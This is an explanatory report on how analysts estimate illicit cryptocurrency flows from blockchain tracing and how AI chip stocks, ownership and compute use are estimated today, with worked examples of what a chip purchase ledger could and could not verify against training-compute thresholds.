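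When someone is measuring a total, missed addresses cause much larger errors than false ones. Suppose a market received $100 million, spread evenly over its addresses. A tracer who finds 25 per cent of them counts $25 million. If one in every 200 addresses on the tracer's list belonged to someone else and had received a similar amount, the false addresses would add about $125,000. The missed addresses remove $75 million, about 600 times as much. A prosecutor is more concerned with avoiding false links, since one could put an innocent person on trial. Marrinan points out that the tracing companies work mainly for law enforcement, so they aim for at least 99 per cent accuracy and accept that they will miss a lot.

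Scaling up the total doesn't solve the problem. If the money is spread evenly, then

true total = measured total ÷ share of addresses found

This means multiplying by about four for BestMixer and by 1.05 for Wall Street Market. Nobody knows the right multiplier for a service that police haven't seized. The money is also spread unevenly, and Lubbertsen and colleagues found that coverage changed over time and depended heavily on identifying certain key addresses.

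Estimates of illegal cryptocurrency transactions tend to be too low for the most recent year, because tracers have had the least time to find the addresses involved. In *The 2024 Crypto Crime Report* (2024), Chainalysis raised its estimate for 2022 from $20.6 billion to $39.6 billion. A single fraud case accounted for $8.7 billion of the increase, and the rest came from newly identified addresses and from counting more services in countries under sanctions. The same report put 2023 at $24.2 billion and described this as a significant drop. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the 2023 figure to $46.1 billion, which is more than the revised figure for 2022.

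The three seized services may also have been easier to trace than most. Contributors to a court brief critical of Chainalysis's tools argue in *Hazy Transparency* (2026), an essay reposted by MEXC, that tracing companies had known about all three for years and could have built their methods around them. That objection is fair, but their own test is weaker. They applied the shared-input rule to transactions rewritten from Tornado Cash, a mixer on another blockchain, and got false-positive rates of at least 7 per cent. They acknowledge that the rule's assumptions don't hold for Tornado Cash at all, so a high rate was almost guaranteed.

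### The shared-input rule on its own

Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026) tested the shared-input rule without any commercial additions in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*. European crypto companies had to report lists of their own addresses, which the researchers compared with the clusters the rule produced.

On the reported addresses alone, the rule never merged two companies, and it joined 71 per cent of all pairs of addresses that belonged to the same company. But counting pairs gives big companies much more weight. A company with 1,000 addresses has 499,500 pairs, while one with 100 addresses has only 4,950. If the rule grouped the large company perfectly and failed completely on ten small ones, it would still score 91 per cent. One large service similarly largely determined the result here.

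The reported addresses also make up only part of each cluster. When Müller and colleagues scored whole clusters, including addresses that no company had reported, precision fell to 0.36 and recall to 0.44. The rule often put a company's addresses in a larger cluster with outsiders' addresses, which lowers precision, or split them across several clusters, which lowers recall. For some companies it failed almost completely. Researchers are still trying to fix these errors. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses the wider pattern of payments around each address to flag merges that look wrong.

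These scores are much worse than the very low false-positive rates that Lubbertsen and colleagues found. The manual checks that Chainalysis adds probably explain much of the difference, although the two studies covered different kinds of services and used different measures.

Outsiders can do little to check a published figure that depends on a tracing company's private labels. Binance cited Chainalysis data when it announced that only 0.007 per cent of its transaction volume in June 2025 was directly linked to illegal activity. Chainalysis replied that it had not done the analysis and that the figure appeared to leave out some types of crime, according to *Tracing firms say Binance's clean up claims left out key crime stats*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Binance acknowledged that it had excluded hacks and ransomware but stood by its numbers.

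### Trades inside an exchange

All these tests concern payments that reached the ledger. When two customers of the same exchange trade with each other, the exchange only changes the balances in its own database. Suppose Dan deposits 5 bitcoin and sells 2 to Erin, who sells them to Femi, who withdraws them:

| Event | Entry on the public ledger | Balances in the exchange's database |
|---|---|---|
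| Dan deposits 5 bitcoin | 5 bitcoin from Dan to the exchange | Dan 5 |
| Dan sells 2 to Erin | None | Dan 3, Erin 2 |
| Erin sells 2 to Femi | None | Dan 3, Femi 2 |
| Femi withdraws 2 | 2 bitcoin from the exchange to Femi | Dan 3 |

An observer sees 5 bitcoin go in and 2 come out, but doesn't see either trade, the prices, or any sign of Erin. A ledger of compute purchases would also not show a company that trains models on chips it already owns.

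The exchange pays withdrawals from its pooled deposits, so the coins Femi receives may not be Dan's. Anyone who tried to follow Dan's coins through the exchange would end up at an unrelated customer. Investigators therefore stop at the exchange and ask it for the customer's details, which is why *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) describes an exchange's name as arguably the most important label in practice.

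Even when the ledger records a payment, it doesn't show what the payment was for. Chainalysis excludes most ordinary crime from its totals, such as drug dealing paid for in bitcoin, because those payments look almost exactly like legal ones.

### Proof of reserves and the collapse of FTX

Customers of an exchange can't see whether it still has the coins it owes them. Many exchanges now try to reassure customers with a proof of reserves. The exchange publishes a list of its addresses and signs a message with their private keys to show that it controls them. Anyone can then add up the balances on the public ledger.

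The exchange's debts are much harder to check. It can publish a cryptographic commitment to its list of customer balances, a short fingerprint that exposes any later change to the list, and let each customer confirm that the list includes their account. If the exchange leaves out a fraction *p* of its accounts and *n* customers chosen at random check theirs, then

chance that nobody notices = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

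If an exchange leaves out 1 per cent of its accounts and 300 randomly chosen customers check for theirs, the chance that none of them finds an account missing is about 5 per cent. But the customers who check are not a random sample, and a dishonest exchange could leave out accounts that nobody has opened for years. It could also borrow coins for the day of the count, or omit a loan it owes to another company, and no customer's check would reveal either.

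FTX, then one of the largest exchanges, collapsed in November 2022. It had let Alameda Research, a trading firm with the same founder, spend customers' money, and FTX's database allowed Alameda's account to fall below zero. A jury convicted the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later. Chainalysis found that it could not measure the fraud from blockchain data, because it could not tell improper movements of customers' money from proper ones. It therefore made an exception to its usual method and used the $8.7 billion that creditors were claiming. This fraud case accounts for part of its 2022 revision. A count of FTX's coins would have shown what the exchange had, but not how much more it owed. A cloud company could present a similar problem, because inspectors can count its chips, but only its contracts show how much of their time it has promised to customers.

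### Following the Binance theft

Thefts are easier to trace than most crimes because the victim can tell tracers exactly where the money started. On 29 October 2026, an attacker moved about $6.36 billion out of Binance's wallets on ten blockchains, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026). TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, attributes the theft to the North Korean group TraderTraitor. The evidence suggested that the attacker had broken into the system that signs payments from Binance's internet-connected wallets. If so, the blockchains processed the theft as ordinary, correctly signed payments, because a valid signature proves only that someone used the key, not that its owner agreed.

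EconoTimes' *Chainalysis Tracks Binance Theft Funds Through Tron DeFi* (2026) reports that Chainalysis put the amount stolen at $5.912 billion at the time of the theft, while Binance estimated an impact of about $6.3 billion.

By 22 November, about $2.85 billion had been frozen and another $2.35 billion sat in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Investigators could therefore account for $5.2 billion, or about 82 per cent of TRM Labs' total, but Binance had not confirmed how much it had recovered. Companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens usually tied to the dollar, can freeze them, but nobody can freeze bitcoin in a thief's own wallet. The tracing company Elliptic followed $149 million in bitcoin as far as CoinJoins.

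Money also becomes harder to follow when it moves between blockchains. A thief can deposit one currency with a service called a bridge and receive another currency on a different blockchain, and neither ledger has to refer to the other. *LOCARD* (Yu and Knottenbelt, 2026) matches the two sides by time and value. Suppose 3 bitcoin arrive at an address at noon, and during the previous hour one bitcoin cost between 30 and 31 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The method then searches for deposits of roughly 90 to 93 ether in that hour, allowing for fees and price swings. Several unrelated deposits may fit, so it also checks whether different transfers lead back to the same earlier addresses. Yu and Knottenbelt used it to reconstruct parts of the laundering that followed a theft from another exchange, Bybit.

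## How AI compute is estimated today without a ledger

The main buyers and sellers of AI compute are well known, but outsiders can't see what the buyers bought. This differs from Bitcoin, where researchers can see every payment but have to work out who made it. Estimates of AI compute therefore start from financial reports, analysts' price figures, customs records and satellite images of data centres.

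Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, which maintains five datasets on the subject:

| Dataset | What it estimates | Main inputs | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | AI chips delivered, by model and quarter | Chipmakers' revenue, prices, company statements | Smaller chipmakers; retired chips |
| Chip owners | Which companies hold the chips | Chip sales, analysts' customer shares, capital spending | No breakdown for about a quarter of Nvidia's compute |
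| Chip users | Compute available to five AI developers | Power capacity, spending, data on owners and data centres | Chinese developers; how companies divide chips internally |
| Chip imports | Countries where the chips end up | Customs records, domestic production | Two countries' records of the same trade can disagree |
| Large data centres | Capacity of individual sites | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Sites holding most of the world's compute |

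These datasets depend on one another. The owners dataset splits the sales data by owner, and the users dataset draws on the owners and data centres datasets. A mistake about how many chips Nvidia sold would therefore affect most of the other datasets.

### From Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft's chips

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue each quarter, but seldom how many chips it sells. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales explains how to estimate the number of chips from revenue, and its *Methodology* for chip owners explains how to estimate how many went to a single buyer. One example is Microsoft's purchases in Nvidia's fiscal year 2025 (roughly February 2024 to January 2025).

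Nvidia's revenue from computing products that year was $102.3 billion. Software and cloud services made up perhaps 1 to 5 per cent of it, so hardware brought in about $99 billion.

The next step is to divide that sum among chip models. Nvidia told investors it sold $11 billion of its new Blackwell chips in the last quarter of the year. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, made up about 13 per cent of revenue, or $13 billion. That leaves around $75 billion for the H100 and H200, from the older Hopper generation.

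Dividing revenue by price gives the number of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that a Hopper chip cost between $25,000 and $32,000, with a central value of $28,200. The range is wide partly because some customers buy complete servers from Nvidia, and the servers' other components also count as computing revenue. At the central price, $75 billion of Hopper revenue corresponds to 2.7 million chips. Blackwell chips cost between $33,000 and $42,000, so $11 billion corresponds to about 300,000.

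Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. The H100 and H200 count as one each and a Blackwell as about 2.5, which brings the total to 3.4 million.

Nvidia doesn't publish Microsoft's share. Bloomberg's analysts put it at 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue, and chip counts from the research firm Omdia imply about 18 per cent. As data centres accounted for some 88 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, Epoch AI uses 21 per cent of data-centre revenue. It then adjusts for the discount that the largest buyers get:

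chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

Here *h* is the hyperscalers' share of sales, about half, and *d* is their discount, about 5 to 10 per cent. A hyperscaler therefore gets 3 to 6 per cent more chips than you would estimate from its share of revenue.

| Step | Calculation | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware revenue | $102.3 billion × 97% | $99 billion | $97–101 billion |
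| Hopper revenue | Subtract $11 billion for Blackwell and 13% for the H20 | $75 billion | $74–77 billion |
| Hopper chips | Divide by $28,200 | 2.7 million | 2.3–3.1 million |
| Blackwell chips | $11 billion ÷ $37,200 | 0.30 million | 0.26–0.33 million |
| H100-equivalents | Hopper × 1 + Blackwell × 2.5 | 3.4 million | 3.0–3.9 million |
| Microsoft's purchases | × 21% × 1.045 | 0.75 million | 0.55–0.91 million |

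The ranges come from doing the calculation with the lowest value at every step, then with the highest. For Microsoft's share, the lowest value is 18 per cent, an estimate for the following year based on its capital spending, and the highest is 22 per cent. Epoch AI instead repeats its calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. It reports the middle result and a 90 per cent interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent of results.

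Most of the error comes from the price and from Microsoft's share. Omdia counted 485,000 Hopper chips bought by Microsoft in 2024, while the calculation above gives about 590,000. Omdia's total for all buyers was also lower, possibly because it covered only part of the year. The gap is larger for Meta. Omdia counted 224,000 Hoppers, but Meta had said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 that year. Meta never confirmed whether it did.

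### When companies publish a count

Chip companies sometimes publish how many chips they have shipped, so estimates can be checked against their figures, much as Chainalysis's data was compared with seized records. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. (His slide gave 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is 6.84 million against Nvidia's 7 million. The model's estimate of total computing power is about 7 per cent too low, because it undercounts Blackwells and each one has the computing power of 2.5 Hoppers.

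The match is close partly because Epoch AI raised its assumed Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025, in part to fit Huang's figures. Epoch AI's *Changelog* also records a bug that had made the model use higher Nvidia prices than intended, and so count too few chips. Huang's figures are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. He put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip, but Epoch AI estimates about $126 billion from the accounts.

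Amazon's compute is harder to estimate because the company designs its own Trainium chips and rents out computing time on them, so there are no chip sales to count. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon reported 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure.

Epoch AI had started from two large data centres that Amazon runs for Anthropic, which it thinks held about a million Trainium2 chips. To estimate the total number of Trainium2 chips, it guessed what share of Anthropic's were at those sites (70 to 85 per cent) and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used (60 to 90 per cent). Multiplying the middle values implies that the two sites held about 58 per cent of all Trainium2 chips. If they did hold a million, their share of Amazon's total would be above 70 per cent. A revised version of this method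 gives a total of 1.9 million, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, which does include Amazon's number. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's number.

Cambricon, a small Chinese chipmaker, comes closest to providing an actual count. Its annual report listed sales of 117,436 units for 2025. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centres, which left around 110,000 AI chips, each with roughly a quarter of the computing power of an H100.

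### Google, AMD and Huawei

Google buys its TPUs from the chip company Broadcom, which oversees their production. Broadcom made $20 billion from AI products in 2025, and its executives said that about 65 per cent came from custom chips. Of that $13 billion, Epoch AI assigns about $12 billion to Google.

Since there is no list price for a TPU, Epoch AI adds up the estimated cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

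price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The seventh-generation TPU costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make. At a 60 per cent margin, Google would pay between $11,500 and $13,750 per chip. Epoch AI also allows for other margins, and its median estimate is $12,000. One research firm puts the price at $8,000, in which case the same money bought 50 per cent more chips.

AMD combines its AI chips with ordinary server processors in its accounts. It said AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for most quarters of 2025 Epoch AI had to estimate their share of data-centre revenue. Its estimates ranged from 25 to 53 per cent, depending on the quarter.

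The widest disagreement is over Huawei. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and the brokerage Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had been using imported silicon and memory. Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis and estimates 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. If Huawei's total was only 200,000 Ascend chips, that would come to about 150,000 H100-equivalents at most, which is below Epoch's interval.

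### The world total

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The current documentation puts it at about 20 million by the end of 2025, more than half of it sold that year. Adding Cambricon to the dataset accounts for only about 35,000 of the increase, and the correction for Amazon lowered the total, so most of the increase must come from later sales and other revisions.

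The stock has grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the computing power sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 would be at least 25 million H100-equivalents, more than everything sold up to the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

Most of the 90 per cent intervals on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page span a factor of about 1.5 either side of the median. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. The total leaves out chips made by Intel and several start-ups, as well as those designed by Meta and Microsoft, which Epoch AI thinks add up to less than a tenth of the world's capacity. It still includes chips that have worn out or gone out of service, but old chips make little difference to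 the total because sales have grown so fast.

Estimates of chip sales can be partly checked against the supply of components. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so Epoch AI estimates how much of each their production would require. It reports in its *FAQ* on these components that its annual figures agree with estimates from JP Morgan, the research firm TrendForce and others. The check is only partial because Epoch AI calculates these figures using chip numbers from its sales dataset. In late 2024, about 38 per cent of the memory supply went to uses outside the tracked categories. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory at the time, ahead of US export controls.

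Some figures that seem independent rely on the same data. For example, a Federal Reserve (2026) comparison of national computing capacity uses Epoch AI's data and treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because little information is public.

An exact count of chips would still need to be converted into computing capacity, and the result depends on the unit. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but running AI agents also depends on the chips' memory and how fast they exchange data. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit computing power.

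### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to the latest estimate, from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million) came from TPUs, Google's own chips, without which it would not have held the most compute.

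Estimates of the five companies' combined share are more reliable than estimates of each company's share, because Nvidia regularly tells investors how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers as a group. In the quarter ending January 2026, the top five accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI adjusts its estimates for individual companies to fit these totals. It raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales from 11 to 13 per cent because the lower figure implied that Meta was spending a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia chips than before, during an AI boom.

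Ownership here roughly means control of the hardware. If OpenAI rents chips from Oracle, Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip owners assigns them to Oracle. The dataset has treated Google as the owner of every TPU, which was accurate until the end of 2025. In late 2025 and early 2026, however, Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own itself. Epoch AI assumes that few or none of them arrived before 2026. Broadcom mentioned one gigawatt of them for 2026, which would be about 600,000 chips.

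Data is much sparser outside the biggest companies. About a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to owners whom Epoch AI can't list in full, including dozens of neoclouds, government-backed projects, research laboratories and ordinary businesses. A few publish figures. Tesla, for example, reported 120,000 H100-equivalents of training capacity in September 2025.

### From electricity to chips

A data centre's power capacity gives a rough idea of how many chips it can run. For example, during 2024 CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, grew its fleet from 53,000 chips to 250,000 and its power capacity from 70 to 360 megawatts. Dividing the extra 290 megawatts by the extra 197,000 chips gives 1,472 watts per chip, including power for the rest of the server and the networking equipment.

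In 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave had bought new chips in the same mix as Nvidia's customers outside China, and that the newest chips needed about 2,100 to 2,300 watts each. It estimated that CoreWeave was running 497,000 chips at the end of the year, equivalent to 781,000 H100s.

At typical rental prices, those chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The estimate's 90 per cent interval is only 3 per cent either way, which is probably too narrow. It allows for uncertainty about Nvidia's sales, delivery delays and power use, but not for the chance that CoreWeave bought a different mix of chips.

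For individual large sites, Epoch AI estimates power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, then converts it in a similar way. These estimates are less precise, with an 80 per cent interval that spans a factor of 1.5 in either direction, but they can still show large differences between sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. But the sites in the dataset hold only a minority of the world's AI compute, and a method based on power doesn't count chips that are still in boxes.

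### Who uses the compute

In September 2026 Epoch AI published its first estimates of the compute that leading developers actually have available, whether they own it or rent it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
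| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they come to about 6.1 million, or some 30 per cent of the world total.

OpenAI is the only one of these companies that has disclosed its total power capacity over several years. That capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute works out to about 920 H100-equivalents per megawatt, close to the 864 it found at a large data centre that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval is narrowest for SpaceXAI, which owns most of its compute, nearly all of it in two data centres near Memphis that Epoch AI tracks.

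The figures for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are the least certain, even though their parent companies own many chips. Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers, and products such as search and advertising, and it doesn't publish the split. DeepMind's estimated share ranges from about 20 to 50 per cent of Google's total. Epoch AI (2026) says there is "some guesswork involved" in setting the uncertainty in these models.

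These estimates are a year old. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It is hard to convert spending into a number of chips, because rental prices change and some of the money pays for other infrastructure.

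### Where the chips end up

Epoch AI's newest dataset, from October 2026, uses customs records to estimate which countries AI chips go to. By this estimate, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips made in China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the same figures in *The Epoch Brief*.

The American figure of 72 per cent is close to the hyperscalers' 71 per cent only by coincidence. The hyperscalers' figure includes chips that these five companies keep abroad, while the American figure includes all chips in America, whoever owns them.

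The owners data, which leaves out smuggled chips, puts China's share at just over 5 per cent, about half the customs figure. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would raise the share to between 8 and 9 per cent. The rest of the gap could come from foreign companies' chips in China, differences in the periods covered, or error.

Customs officials record goods by broad product category and value, so analysts have to convert a shipment of servers into chips. Servers also pass through several countries on their way to a data centre. Waugh (2026) found in *Trade in AI-Related Products* that Mexico and Taiwan together make up about half of America's trade in AI-related goods. The importing and exporting countries' records may not match either. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China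 (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

### What a purchase ledger would replace

A complete purchase ledger would turn some of these estimates into counts and leave others much as they are:

| Item | Evidence today | With a purchase ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips sold | Revenue divided by an estimated price | Count |
| Price | Press reports and analysts' estimates | Exact price of each sale |
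| Date | Quarterly revenue, with delivery lags of weeks or months | Date of each sale and delivery |
| Buyer | Analysts' customer shares, checked against capital spending | Name on each contract |
| Computing power | Published chip speeds | Same conversion, from exact numbers |
| Idle chips | Power capacity, estimated installation delays | Still an estimate |
| Allocation inside a company | Very little | Still an estimate |
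| Training or serving customers | Occasional reports about spending | Still an estimate |

A ledger would replace the range of 0.55 to 0.91 million for Microsoft's purchases in the worked example with a single number. It would help much less for DeepMind. It could replace Google's estimated 5 million H100-equivalents with a count, but it would not record chips moving from advertising to DeepMind, because that involves no purchase.

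Even without a ledger, Nvidia's sales are known to within perhaps 15 per cent for each chip generation, and it is clear without an exact count that world capacity is growing fast and that five American companies own most of it. A ledger would add most for the quarter of Nvidia's compute held by smaller owners, who probably include some of the buyers that interest export officials.

Even Nvidia doesn't have a complete list of who ends up with its chips. It sells many of them to server makers, and around 20 per cent of its revenue in its latest fiscal year came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan. Nvidia estimated that 76 per cent of its data-centre sales to those customers were for end customers in the United States and Europe. It bases such estimates on purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, according to an explanation quoted by Epoch AI. A ledger would have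 to record the server makers' sales as well as Nvidia's to replace these estimates with a count.

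## What purchase records can and cannot say about use

If a purchase ledger accurately recorded every sale and rental of AI chips, anyone could work out how many chips a company should have, but the ledger would show much less about what the company did with them.

### Balancing the stock

To check a company's chips against its purchases, inspectors start from the last count and adjust it for everything that has changed since, much as nuclear inspectors do for uranium:

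unaccounted compute = opening stock + receipts − shipments − retirements − chips counted

Say a cloud company had 50,000 chips in January. Over the year it received 30,000, shipped 5,000 to other owners and scrapped 2,000, so it should have 73,000 in December. Inspectors count 71,500:

50,000 + 30,000 − 5,000 − 2,000 − 71,500 = 1,500 chips

The 1,500 chips may be in a hidden data centre, or the inspectors may have miscounted. Chips have serial numbers, so a complete count could be exact, but opening every server in a building with 70,000 chips would take a long time. Inspectors would more likely estimate the total from a random sample. If the estimate has a standard error of 1 per cent, or about 715 chips, it will fall within 1,400 chips of the true number 19 times out of 20. A gap of 1,500 is then barely large enough to suggest that chips are missing. With a standard error of 2 per cent,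 the margin is 2,800 and the gap could easily be chance. With 0.2 per cent, the margin is 280 and the chips are almost certainly missing.

How much a gap in the records matters depends on what the missing chips could do. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 1,500 H100s would need more than six months for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in European law. The same percentage error covers far more chips at a larger company. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, and one per cent of them, 50,000, could finish the same run in six days.

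The ledger would supply only some of the terms in the equation. Receipts and shipments are mostly sales, so they would appear, although the ledger would need delivery dates to avoid treating chips in transit as missing. It would not record scrapped chips, because scrapping is not a sale. The figure of 2,000 retirements comes from the company itself, and the gap would have disappeared if the company had claimed 3,500. Inspectors would want to see the scrapped chips or proof that they had been destroyed.

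American licence applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds now, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026) in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Only data centres with a special approved status have to keep them and report twice a year. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have governments collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server makers, and compare them with the clusters that owners declare. That comparison would also need a reliable count of retired chips.

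### One batch of chips, four entries

Adding up a ledger's entries can greatly overstate the number of chips. In this invented example, a single batch of 100,000 chips passes through four contracts:

| Entry | Seller and buyer | Price | Chips listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Chip designer to server maker | $3 billion | 100,000 |
| Resale | Server maker to neocloud | $3.5 billion | 100,000 |
| Lease | Neocloud to hyperscaler | $5 billion | 100,000 |
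| Second lease | Hyperscaler to AI developer | $6 billion | 100,000 |
| Sum of entries | | $17.5 billion | 400,000 |

The $17.5 billion doesn't measure anything useful. The neocloud paid $3.5 billion for the hardware, and the developer pays $6 billion to use it. Counting only what each seller adds to the price gives 3 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 1 = $6 billion, the same as the final payment. Statisticians use this method to avoid double counting when they measure national income.

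Some chips are sold more times than others before they reach their users. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server makers, and some from resellers, which get their stock from a few large distributors. Avellar and Grunewald describe the resellers as a diffuse network of smaller firms around the world. One chip might therefore appear in a single sale and another in four, so dividing every total by four would not correct for the repeated counting.

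Researchers who studied Bitcoin had to infer which transfers were spurious, but a chip ledger could avoid much of that guesswork if each entry included a few extra fields. Serial numbers would let a reader count each chip once, provided that server makers recorded which chips went into which server. A reference to the chips' previous entry would link a resale to the original sale. Each entry would also have to state whether it recorded a sale or a lease. A company identifier that named the parent firm would keep a transfer between two subsidiaries from looking like a new purchase. With these fields, a reader could identify a chip's owner as the buyer in its latest sale, and its user as the customer in the latest lease still running.

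Hourly cloud rental needs a different method, since a customer may get different chips each time. Here the ledger would have to track chip-hours:

chip-hours available to a company = chip-hours owned + chip-hours rented in − chip-hours rented out

The 100,000 chips supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the neocloud rents all those hours to the hyperscaler, which keeps 12 million and rents the other 60 million to the developer. The hours kept by the hyperscaler and the developer add up to 72 million. If the contracts left customers with more than that in total, the neocloud or the hyperscaler would have sold some hours twice.

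### From purchases to training runs

Now suppose the developer rents all 100,000 chips for 90 days, that they are H100s, and that they run at 40 per cent of peak speed:

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The contract would not show the 40 per cent utilisation or how many of the 90 days the chips spent working. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts utilisation at 20 to 60 per cent for language-model training and a typical large run at two to four months. Within those ranges, 100,000 chips could perform between 1 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. Using 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit would roughly double the peak speed, and therefore the upper figure.

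Even an exact total would fit very different activities:

| What the developer does with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Training compute per model | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large training run | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Thirty equal runs | About 10²⁵ | Borderline | No |
| Serving users of an existing model | None | No | No |

Serving users can use all of this capacity. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and needs about two FLOP per token for each parameter it uses. A model using 100 billion parameters could therefore process about 1.5 quadrillion tokens with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

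According to Erben and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time, on 16,384 H100s. That is about 5 per cent of the 350,000 H100s that Meta had publicly said it was acquiring. A ledger entry for the full order would not have shown how large a model Meta was training, or even that it was training one.

The columns for 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ match current legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, address serious risks and report incidents, although the developer may argue that the model is not dangerous.

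California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026), and both laws define a separate class of large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois joined them in July 2026 with a law that requires independent safety audits. Dunne (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set with the same scope and definitions.

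EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller developers. He put the leading models at around 10²⁷. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would take about three days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, 29 days to reach 10²⁶ and 289 days to reach 10²⁷. A company that rented these chips for a year could reach all three levels or none, depending on how it used them.

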